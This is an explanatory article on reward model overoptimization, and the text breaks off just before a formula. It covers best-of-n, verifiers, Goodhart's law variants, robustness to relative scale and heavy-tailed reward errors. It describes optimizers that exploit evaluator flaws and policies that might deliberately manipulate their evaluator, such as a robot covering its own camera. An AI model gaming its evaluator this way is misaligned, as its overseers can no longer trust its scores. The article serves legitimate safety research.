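# When an AI agent's optimizer outscales its evaluator

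## An agent made of an optimizer and an evaluator

Many AI systems pair an optimizer with an evaluator. The evaluator scores outputs, and the optimizer generates, selects or learns outputs to raise that score. The evaluator is usually a neural network trained to imitate a judgement that would be impractical to make by hand every time, such as which of two answers a reader would prefer or whether a proof holds. Like any learned approximation, it makes mistakes. A weak optimizer seldom runs into them, but a stronger one, which tries many more outputs or trains for longer against the same evaluator, finds more outputs that score well only because the evaluator misjudges them. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the quality of the outputs stalls or falls.

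### The two parts at work

A simple example is the system in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which solves school math problems. The researchers collected 8,500 word problems, each taking two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and fine-tuned a language model on 7,500 of them. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, which maps inputs to outputs or actions. They then had the policy write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second language model on the results to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. This second model is a verifier, a model that judges whether an answer, or a step in it, is correct. Given a new problem, the policy writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier ranks highest. Drawing n outputs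 and keeping the highest scorer is called best-of-n. Here it improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

Many requests, such as those for a summary or advice, have no final answer that can be marked right or wrong. For these, developers show people two outputs at a time, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They can use the reward model's scores for best-of-n, as they would a verifier's, or for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the policy gives high-scoring answers on the first attempt, without having to generate several and select the best.

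The two kinds of evaluator overlap in use. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a verifier as the reward model to train a model to write mathematical proofs.

### Score, quality and pressure

The proxy reward is the evaluator's score, which the optimizer raises. To find out whether quality rises with it, an experimenter needs a separate measure to stand for true quality, called the gold reward. In the school problems, this is whether the final answer is right. Measuring preferences is harder, because people would have to judge a great many outputs at every stage of the optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, used the labels to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million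 to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against a small model and treated the large model's score as the true quality. The gold model in such experiments is generally much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

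However, "gold" means true only by stipulation. Gao and colleagues point out that even real human labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a labeller picks an output that only appears to do the job. The school problems have a milder form of this defect, because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and are still marked correct.

Overoptimization is optimizing past the point where the gold reward starts to fall as the proxy reward rises. Cobbe and colleagues saw it when they varied the number of solutions that a 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. On average, the best score among n solutions can only go up as n grows, so beyond that point the extra solutions raised the proxy reward, the verifier's score, while lowering the gold reward, accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues attribute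 the decline to solutions that happen to fool the verifier. Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Some papers use "overoptimization" for a plateau in the gold reward as well as a decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the strict definition, which requires the gold reward to fall. The strict definition is more useful because a decline means that a weaker optimizer would have done better, whereas a plateau means only that the extra effort was wasted.

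Optimization pressure is how hard an optimizer selects for the score. In best-of-n, the obvious measure is n. The KL divergence between the optimized policy and the policy it started from works for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is now than it was at the start. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a policy originally gave an answer once in a hundred attempts and now gives it every time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

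For best-of-n there is a formula, which Gao and colleagues use:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the expression above, let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. For that output to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the expression, provided that ties in the score are negligible. Best-of-100 comes to 3.6 nats, best-of-1,000 to 5.9, and best-of-60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, to about 10.

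KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. A policy can also drift far from its starting point in directions that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

### Robustness to scale

In the AI Alignment Forum post *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asked what happens to a proposed AI design when the system's capabilities change. A design is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to imagine that the system fully maximizes whatever it optimizes. In one of Garrabrant's examples, designers add restrictions so that the best way for the system to do its task has a side effect they want. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect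 no longer occurs.

A design is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the system being powerful enough. Suppose a system predicts what humans would approve of and acts on the predictions. If its predictions are perfect, it takes only actions that the predicted humans would endorse. If they are worse, the errors may multiply, particularly if the system stacks many predicted humans on top of one another, and it could end up pursuing something more or less random. Garrabrant expected only that a design fail gracefully when scaled down, not that it keep working.

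Robustness to relative scale is the property that matters most for an optimizer and an evaluator. A design has it if it does not depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful. In Garrabrant's example, one part of a system suggests plans and another, the verifier, checks them for problems. If developers scale up the suggester but leave the verifier unchanged, the suggester may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Suppose the verifier passes one bad plan in a thousand. A suggester that considers ten plans will rarely find one that wrongly passes, but a suggester that considers a million will find many. If some of those look better than any good plan, it will propose them.

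Garrabrant worried about designs that lack these properties because he thought AI was early on its capabilities curve and large differences in power could appear quickly. He also acknowledged that robustness to scale is very hard to achieve, and that developers may have to rely on systems without it and be careful not to push them too far.

In a comment under the post, Adam Shimi doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two properties. He argued that there is no general reason to expect the parts of a system to differ much in power, especially in adversarial training, where both parts learn by the same approach. He granted that some proposals might depend on a version of the property. His objection has some force for parts that learn together, but less for a reward model whose weights stay fixed while the policy continues to train against it, or for a verifier whose operator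 can raise n from 100 to 10,000 by changing a setting. In those cases, the balance shifts even though nobody has built a larger model.

### Relative scale as a problem of subsystems

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) included relative scale in a larger theory of agents that belong to the world they act on. Such agents consist of parts, as everything else in the world does. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of ensuring that those parts do not work against each other "subsystem alignment".

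Their illustration is a deliberately crude agent with two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem, which corresponds to the evaluator, forms beliefs about the world. The instrumental subsystem, which corresponds to the optimizer, chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes too capable relative to the epistemic one, it may corrupt the beliefs so that it appears more successful, without changing the world. A simple case would be a cleaning robot that covered its own camera and so got no further evidence of dirt.

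Demski and Garrabrant concede that it is not very realistic to treat subsystems as separate agents with goals of their own. Best-of-n, for example, only samples outputs and sorts them by the verifier's score. That is enough to bring outputs the verifier overrates to the top, even though nothing in the process intends to deceive it. "Fooling the evaluator" is shorthand for that result, whatever produces it.

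One reason they give for building an agent out of parts that can conflict is that a subsystem usually cannot carry the whole system's goal, so it gets a simpler stand-in. The designer then has to find a way to get the subsystem to do a task rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing the task. An optimizer that receives only a score cannot distinguish between the two.

Their example from machine learning is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, produces synthetic images or other data, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates whether a given item is real or synthetic. The generator trains to raise the discriminator's estimate that its products are real, and the discriminator trains to tell them from real ones. Training can fail if either network gets too strong, because the training signal disappears. If the discriminator rejects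 every synthetic image with near certainty, for example, a small change to an image makes almost no difference to its score, so the generator has no direction in which to improve. In this case the evaluator has outgrown the optimizer, and learning stops without any bad output receiving a high score. A mismatch in scale can therefore cause more than one kind of failure. Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that their crude agent might also go wrong if its epistemic part became too strong.

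They do not treat a lack of robustness as fatal to a proposal, but they think the designer of a system that lacks it needs strong reasons to believe the system is at the right scale. They also think an agent with intelligent parts should not count on outsmarting those parts.

### Where the agent begins and ends

To call the pair "one agent" takes some care, because the parts are not always present at the same time.

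In search, the agent includes both the policy and the verifier. Each time someone asks a question, the policy writes candidate answers and the verifier chooses among them, so replacing the verifier may change the next answer.

In reward-model training, the evaluator shapes the policy, but developers usually release the policy without it. Deleting the reward model after release would not change the policy's answers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that once training has finished, a model's outputs no longer depend on the objective used to select it. If an agent here contains both an optimizer and an evaluator, it must be the training process.

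That may sound like a strained use of the word "agent", but a formal account of agency supports it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat on the wall carries on as before, so by this test it is not an agent. The thermostat together with the people who designed it is one, since they would have designed it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent, while the policy that comes out of it generally does not, because its weights no longer change. (A language model that acts differently when its prompt describes changed consequences might pass the test with fixed weights. The reward model would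 still be no part of it.)

During search, an operator can upset the balance between the optimizer and the evaluator by sampling more answers, and can improve it immediately by installing a better verifier. After training, whatever habits the reward model overrated are already in the policy's weights, so a better reward model will help only if the developers train again or start using it at deployment.

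DeepSeekMath-V2 falls between the two cases. Shao and colleagues used a verifier to train the proof writer, and their final model does both jobs. In the runs that used the most compute, it starts with 64 candidate proofs for a problem, writes 64 assessments of each, and refines the best candidates for up to 16 rounds. One set of weights fills both roles, so neither can have more parameters than the other, but the model can still be better at one role than the other. Before Shao and colleagues trained the proof writer to assess its own work, it tended to rate its proofs correct when asked to write and assess them in one go, even where the separate verifier easily found flaws.

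Another established convention leaves the evaluator out of the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of notes that reproduces part of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, always treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. Under this convention, a policy that exploits its reward model is an agent doing well at a badly set task. The same training run can also be described as one part of an agent exploiting another, if the agent is defined to include the reward model.

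Neither boundary is uniquely correct. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that many learning algorithms behave identically wherever the analyst draws the line, although the assumptions behind a mathematical analysis may hold for one choice and fail for another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, so any measurement of agency depends on which one is chosen. The choice doesn't change any measured proxy or gold reward, but it might change what the failure is called. For studying relative scale, it is convenient to draw the boundary around the whole process in which the evaluator's score influences the outputs, which is the running system in the case of search and the training process in the case of a reward model.

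### What "scale" can mean

"The optimizer has outscaled the evaluator" is an incomplete statement until somebody says which quantity has grown. At least four are in play.

| Quantity | For the optimizer | For the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Size of the policy | Size of the reward model or verifier |
| Training data | Examples the policy learned from beforehand | Preference comparisons or marked solutions |
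| Search budget | Outputs sampled per question | Number and length of the judgements on each output |
| Training against the evaluator | Steps of reinforcement learning, or the KL divergence reached | Rounds of retraining on the optimizer's new outputs |

An optimizer can be enlarged by using a larger model or by drawing more samples. These can vary independently and have opposite effects. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the two models separately, a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. When they kept the models the same and sampled more than 400 solutions, results got worse. The likely reason is that a larger policy writes a bigger share of correct solutions, which helps under almost any verifier, whereas drawing more samples from the same policy leaves that share unchanged and only makes selection on the verifier's score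 more severe. An optimizer can therefore have far more parameters than its evaluator without harm.

An evaluator's accuracy can also depend on how it uses extra computation. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking the individual steps of difficult mathematical solutions, compares two ways of giving a 20-billion-parameter verifier more computation. Sampling many quick judgements had little effect on its accuracy. Letting it reason longer about each step worked better.

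Aouad and colleagues connect one measure of the optimizer with one measure of the evaluator. They suppose that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that the evaluator's information comes from M pairwise comparisons, and that the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point. The gain in gold reward then cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is the larger one, additional pressure cannot raise the ceiling, however cleverly anybody fits the reward model to the comparisons. For best-of-n, K grows roughly as log n, so the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to n if the data are not to become the constraint. The model is an idealization, but for this pair of quantities it gives relative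 scale an exact meaning.

Developers can also try to scale the evaluator along with the optimizer. As their proof writer improved, Shao and colleagues used more computation on verification to label new proofs that were hard to check, then retrained the verifier on those labels.

### A bad objective or a bad balance

AI safety researchers commonly sort failures by where the mismatch lies. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between what the designers intend and the objective they train on. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between that objective and what the trained model pursues. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gives the example of a model that developers reward for reaching the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the model may head for the arrow instead of the end. This failure is inner because the objective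 was sound but the model learned a different one. If the developers had rewarded the model for touching green arrows, the failure would have been outer. Researchers disagree about how well either label fits an overoptimized reward model.

Suppose a policy has learned to write answers that its reward model overrates. One diagnosis is a misspecified objective, meaning one that does not give the designers what they want even when it is pursued successfully. On this view, the reward model's score was never the right target, and a stronger optimizer only exposed the problem. The other diagnosis is a lack of robustness to relative scale, meaning the score was a good enough guide for an optimizer of a certain strength, but the design failed when the optimizer grew and the evaluator did not. Someone who accepts the first diagnosis will look for a better objective, while someone who accepts the second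 will try to strengthen the evaluator as the optimizer grows, or else limit the optimizer. Which diagnosis is right when an optimizer outscales its evaluator, and can we find out through experiments that scale the two parts separately?

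## How selection magnifies an evaluator's errors

Even when an evaluator's scores are right on average, its highest score tends to be too high, which can mislead anyone who acts on it. An output reaches the top of a ranking partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator happened to overrate it. How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed, and especially on whether the largest ones fall on bad outputs.

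### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have the same problem. A company choosing between projects might estimate the net present value of each and pick the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a company that takes such estimates at face value should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate is the true value plus noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each is right on average. But the largest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets a true value of zero.

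If an evaluator's error, meaning its estimate minus the true value, averages zero on each option, then its error on the option it rates highest averages zero or more. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher, so its error is at least as large. The error on the truly best option averages zero because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates. The argument doesn't require the noise to be normal or the errors on different options to be independent.

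The optimizer's curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this effect understated the disappointment, and they later corrected them (Smith and Winkler, 2007). If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the best option has the top estimate 73% of the time. If they are spaced three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07, and the best option has the top estimate 98% of the time.

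Someone who uses noisy but unbiased estimates to choose among three worthless options is disappointed but loses nothing, because no other choice would have been better. Overoptimization involves a real loss, and this kind of noise alone is not enough to cause it.

### Noise that disappoints without reversing

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. Let X be the quality of an output and Z the evaluator's noise, independent of each other and both normal, and let the score be S = X + Z. The expected quality of an output with score s is then

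E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an output that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the output is expected to be only 1 point better. As long as quality varies at all, the fraction is positive, so a higher score goes with higher expected quality. More selection therefore keeps helping, though each further gain may be tiny.

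Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within narrow bounds. The gold reward in their experiments rose and then fell, so they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or another effect was involved.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy. The chooser starts with a prior belief about how good options usually are, combines it with each estimate, and ranks the options by the result. In the formula above, the chooser would replace each score with the expected quality on the right-hand side. This removes the disappointment, but it shrinks every score by the same factor, so the same output still ranks first.

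Correcting scores for noise changes which output is chosen only if the evaluator is noisier about some outputs than others. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1. An output that scores 3 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected quality of 0.75, while one that scores 2 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1, so the output with the lower score is the better choice. To apply this correction to a reward model, a developer would need to know where its scores are unreliable, and those may be the regions with the least data.

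### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, classify the ways optimizing a metric can break its relationship to the goal. They call it *regressional* Goodhart when the metric equals the goal plus noise. They consider this the most fundamental form because no inexact metric can avoid it. If the noise is normally distributed, this form cannot make the expected value of the goal fall as selection on the metric gets stronger.

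In *extremal* Goodhart, the optimizer pushes the metric to values that occur only in unfamiliar circumstances, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose the quality of an answer is 10L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, and the reward model learned from answers of up to 200 words. Quality climbs almost linearly from 0 to 16 in that range, so the reward model may learn that longer is better. But quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero by 1,000, so selecting for length eventually makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as an example, and they expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline they measured.

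The other cause is a change of regime, where a description that is correct for the familiar region fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instruments can withstand. The reading is a good guide to damage up to that point, where the relationship between the two changes.

A decline can also occur without noise if the metric omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a robot that divides limited resources among several attributes people value, guided by a proxy that includes only some of them. Any resources used on an omitted attribute could have raised the proxy instead. If the optimization converges, it therefore drives the omitted attributes to their minimum, and true utility eventually falls as the proxy rises. This result depends on the attributes competing for the same resources. Otherwise,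 the robot would have no reason to reduce the omitted ones.

Demski and Garrabrant consider the regressional form the easiest of the four to overcome, because a Bayesian estimate already allows for noise. The extremal form is harder because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to raise the metric in a way that bypasses whatever connected it to the goal. Suppose informative drafts tend to be long. An editor who picks the longer of two existing drafts will usually get the more informative one, but an editor who asks for longer drafts may get padding. Best-of-n resembles picking from existing drafts, while reinforcement learning is closer to asking for longer ones.

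By itself, causal Goodhart may only waste effort. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher changes students' grades, which makes the grades useless as a measure of learning but doesn't reduce how much the students learn. Results get worse only if the intervention itself does harm, as padding does to an answer that was already complete. Gao and colleagues expected causal effects in their experiments to look much like regressional ones.

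*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty that the British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more snakes than before. An agent can also exploit a selection process that offers no bounty, by learning which metric a regulator will use and making the options it prefers score well on that metric.

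This form can make matters worse than no optimization at all, but it requires a policy that deliberately manipulates its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do that, and warned that their fitted curves might stop holding once models were strong enough.

### A rare flaw, worked through

A small calculation shows how an evaluator that looks almost perfectly sound can cause a decline. In this example, quality and noise are independent and standard normal for ordinary outputs. One output in 1,000 is flawed, and the evaluator gives every flawed output a score of 10, though its true value is −5. The system uses best-of-n with independent draws.

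Ordinary scores are the sum of two standard normal variables, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. A score of 10 is more than seven standard deviations above average. In a batch of 1,000, the chance that any ordinary output scores higher is less than one in a billion, so a flawed output wins whenever the batch contains one.

The probability that none of the n outputs is flawed is 0.999^n. In that case the top score averages √2·m, where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. By the regressional formula, half of that is real quality, which gives m/√2. If there is at least one flaw in the batch, the result is −5. Hence

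expected true value = 0.999^n · m/√2 − 5 · (1 − 0.999^n)

For n = 100, m is about 2.51, so m/√2 is 1.77. The probability of a clean batch is 0.905. The ordinary outputs contribute 0.905 × 1.77 = 1.60, and the flaw contributes −5 × 0.095 = −0.48, for a total of about 1.13. The same steps give the other rows.

| n | m | Chance of a flaw in the batch | Average top score | Average true value if there were no flaw | Average true value |
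|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.9% | 3.51 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63.2% | 8.01 | 2.29 | −2.32 |

The top score keeps rising as the number of samples grows, but the average true value of the selected output peaks at a little over 40 samples. By about 350, selection no longer helps, and at 1,000 the user would do much better to take a single output at random, which is worth about zero.

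The reversal happens because the two effects grow at different rates. The expected maximum m grows very slowly with n, roughly as the square root of log n, so going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds only about half a point of quality in clean batches. But the chance of meeting a flaw grows almost in proportion to n until that chance is large.

Ordinary tests would barely reveal the flaw. Suppose a developer measures how often the evaluator ranks two random outputs correctly. Without the flaw, its accuracy is 75%. With the flaw, about one pair in 500 contains a flawed output, and the evaluator gets nearly all of those pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy to 74.85%. A developer would need a very large test set to detect such a small difference, yet at n = 1,000 the flaw determines the result most of the time.

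A better evaluator delays the decline. If the flaw occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the average true value peaks at a little over 300 samples, and the peak rises from 1.27 to about 1.83. But it still falls below −2 at 10,000 samples. So in this example, whether the evaluator is good enough depends on n.

The numbers assume, for convenience, that every flawed output gets the same score and that every draw is equally likely to be flawed. In practice, the flaw may be more likely on some prompts than on others, and a policy may be unable to produce it at all. If flawed outputs scored 3 instead of 10, good ordinary outputs would often outscore them in large batches, and the harm would be smaller.

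### Small average error, large regret

The flaw accounts for less than 2% of the evaluator's average absolute error on ordinary draws. Selection makes it dominant by making the outputs that trigger it more common. An output can win only if the policy draws it, so best-of-n makes any given output at most n times as likely as in a single draw. The average absolute error on the winner is therefore at most n times the average on a random output. In the example, the flaw is almost n times as common among winners as among draws when n is small, and 632 times as common at n = 1,000.

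Reinforcement learning does not have this ceiling, because training can concentrate a policy on whatever outputs the evaluator rewards. Suppose an evaluator's error averages 0.01 over the starting policy's outputs. The error could still be 10,000 on an output that appears once in a million draws. A policy that always gives this output has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 14 nats, from the starting policy.

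In reinforcement learning, regret is the gap between the true value of the best available policy and that of the policy chosen. An evaluator's low average error does not guarantee low regret, because the error is averaged over outputs produced before optimization, while regret depends on outputs produced afterward. Guaranteeing low regret requires either a limit on how far optimization moves the policy or an evaluator that is accurate on the optimized policy's outputs.

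More data of the same kind may not supply that accuracy. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues about reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons. Even in a simple linear setting where the fitted reward converges on the true one, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of that reward, which gives lower scores to outputs with little data, succeeds if the comparisons adequately cover the relevant outputs.

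### Errors with heavy tails

How far an optimizer must move from its starting policy to reach a large error depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. It proves that if the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. If utility is light-tailed, such policies have almost the same average utility as the starting policy.

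A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the original policy by giving ordinary outputs nearly all the time and an output with an enormous score very occasionally. Suppose the original policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. A new policy that produces scores above 1,000 once in a hundred attempts raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the original scores were standard normal, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

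If error and utility are instead independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high utility as the penalty shrinks. Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast in a model of optimization that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold. Given independence and some conditions on the tails, as the threshold rises, average utility returns to its level without selection if the errors are heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if they are light-tailed.

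Even independent noise can make the quality of selected outputs decline if its tails are heavy enough. Selection helps at first, then increasingly picks outputs for huge errors unrelated to their quality, and the earlier gains disappear. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the version that applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

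Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model, and average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Their search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and could have missed a more exploitable one. They also measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

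However, Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with reward models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on utility, whereas their favourable results assume that the two are independent. The features that lead a reward model to overestimate an answer most may also make that answer bad. The rare flaw described above is an example, since its largest errors fall on the worst outputs, even though no error can exceed a fixed size by much.

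Errors that depend on quality can do damage even if the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is standard normal, and the evaluator is exactly right about outputs whose utility is below −1 or above 1 but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Outputs that score at least 1 have an average utility of 0.74, but those that score at least 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre outputs with favorable noise. As the threshold rises further, the average eventually turns upward and approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better outputs in the noisy band need less noise to pass. Average utility therefore stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the same noise applied to every output.

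The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL divergence would grow during training. A bounded reward rules out the extreme case but not a decline, since an evaluator with a maximum score of 10 could still have the flaw in the worked example.

### How much an evaluator would need to know

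In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the limiting case of an optimizer that knows its environment completely and chooses whichever policy maximizes a proxy reward over outcomes. The designer fixes the proxy beforehand, and it contains only limited information about the true reward. They ask how many bits of this information the proxy would need for the agent's choice to be safe.

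Marklund and colleagues measure safety against two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about the environment or the reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function, and it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They set a safety threshold V between the values of these two cases and call any performance below it catastrophic.

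Their lower bound on the information in the proxy is

bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ V₀)

where V₀ is the value of maximizing an uninformed reward function, counting bad outcomes as zero, and D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and V₀. The remaining quantity, p, is the attainability: the highest probability, over all possible outcomes, that a capable agent trying to bring about that outcome could do so.

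Suppose V is 0.5 and V₀ is 0.001, so the divergence is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The number is so large because identifying one safe outcome does not help if the agent cannot reach it, so the designer has to supply something like a list of alternatives long enough for one to be possible. A pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 4 million of them.

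Marklund and colleagues then keep the evaluator's information limited and weaken the optimizer instead, by penalizing the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. They prove that if those policies are not all equally good, then for any positive number of bits there is a proxy within that limit and a penalty that together do better than having no information. The theorem does not establish how strong the penalty should be.

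The lower bound relies on two assumptions that make the evaluator's task especially hard. The first is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. The second is that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the agent can attain. Human preferences have far more structure than this, and a reward model uses that structure whenever it correctly scores an answer outside its training data. A realistic evaluator may therefore need much less information than the bound implies, though the theorem does not quantify the difference.

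The theory also leaves out evaluators that keep learning. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask its designer about uncertain outcomes, or that the designer could correct the proxy after seeing what the agent does. The theory does not directly cover a policy whose weights are frozen after training, which may not be maximizing anything when people use it.

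## Training a policy against a reward model

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If the reward model overrates an answer, that answer becomes more common in the next batch, and further training can make it more common still. Researchers have measured how long such training improves a policy before it starts to make it worse. They agree that a better reward model delays the decline, but their results conflict on whether a stronger policy makes it start sooner.

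### The training loop

The comparisons behind a reward model record only which of two answers is better. To get a single score r for every answer, developers usually assume that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into ratings. If two answers have equal scores, it predicts that people will choose each half the time. If one answer scores 2 points higher, it predicts that people will choose that answer 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues set it to the starting policy's average score.

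When the policy trains on these scores, the algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. Many later experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

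Suppose four answers score 9, 8, 8 and 7. Their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If they scored 8.9, 8.8, 8.8 and 8.7, the advantages would be the same. Late in training, when nearly every answer scores close to the maximum, a difference of a tenth of a point can therefore affect the policy as strongly as a whole point did earlier, even if that tenth is only an error in the reward model.

The reward model stays fixed, and the comparisons used to train it often include answers from the starting policy. After many updates, the policy's answers may be longer, more confident or built to a template. The comparisons may contain few answers like these, and the training loop doesn't check whether the reward model still scores them correctly.

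### Gold reward rises, then falls

In the founding experiments on this effect, Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of their proxy reward models and plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In their reinforcement-learning runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

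The gold reward R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

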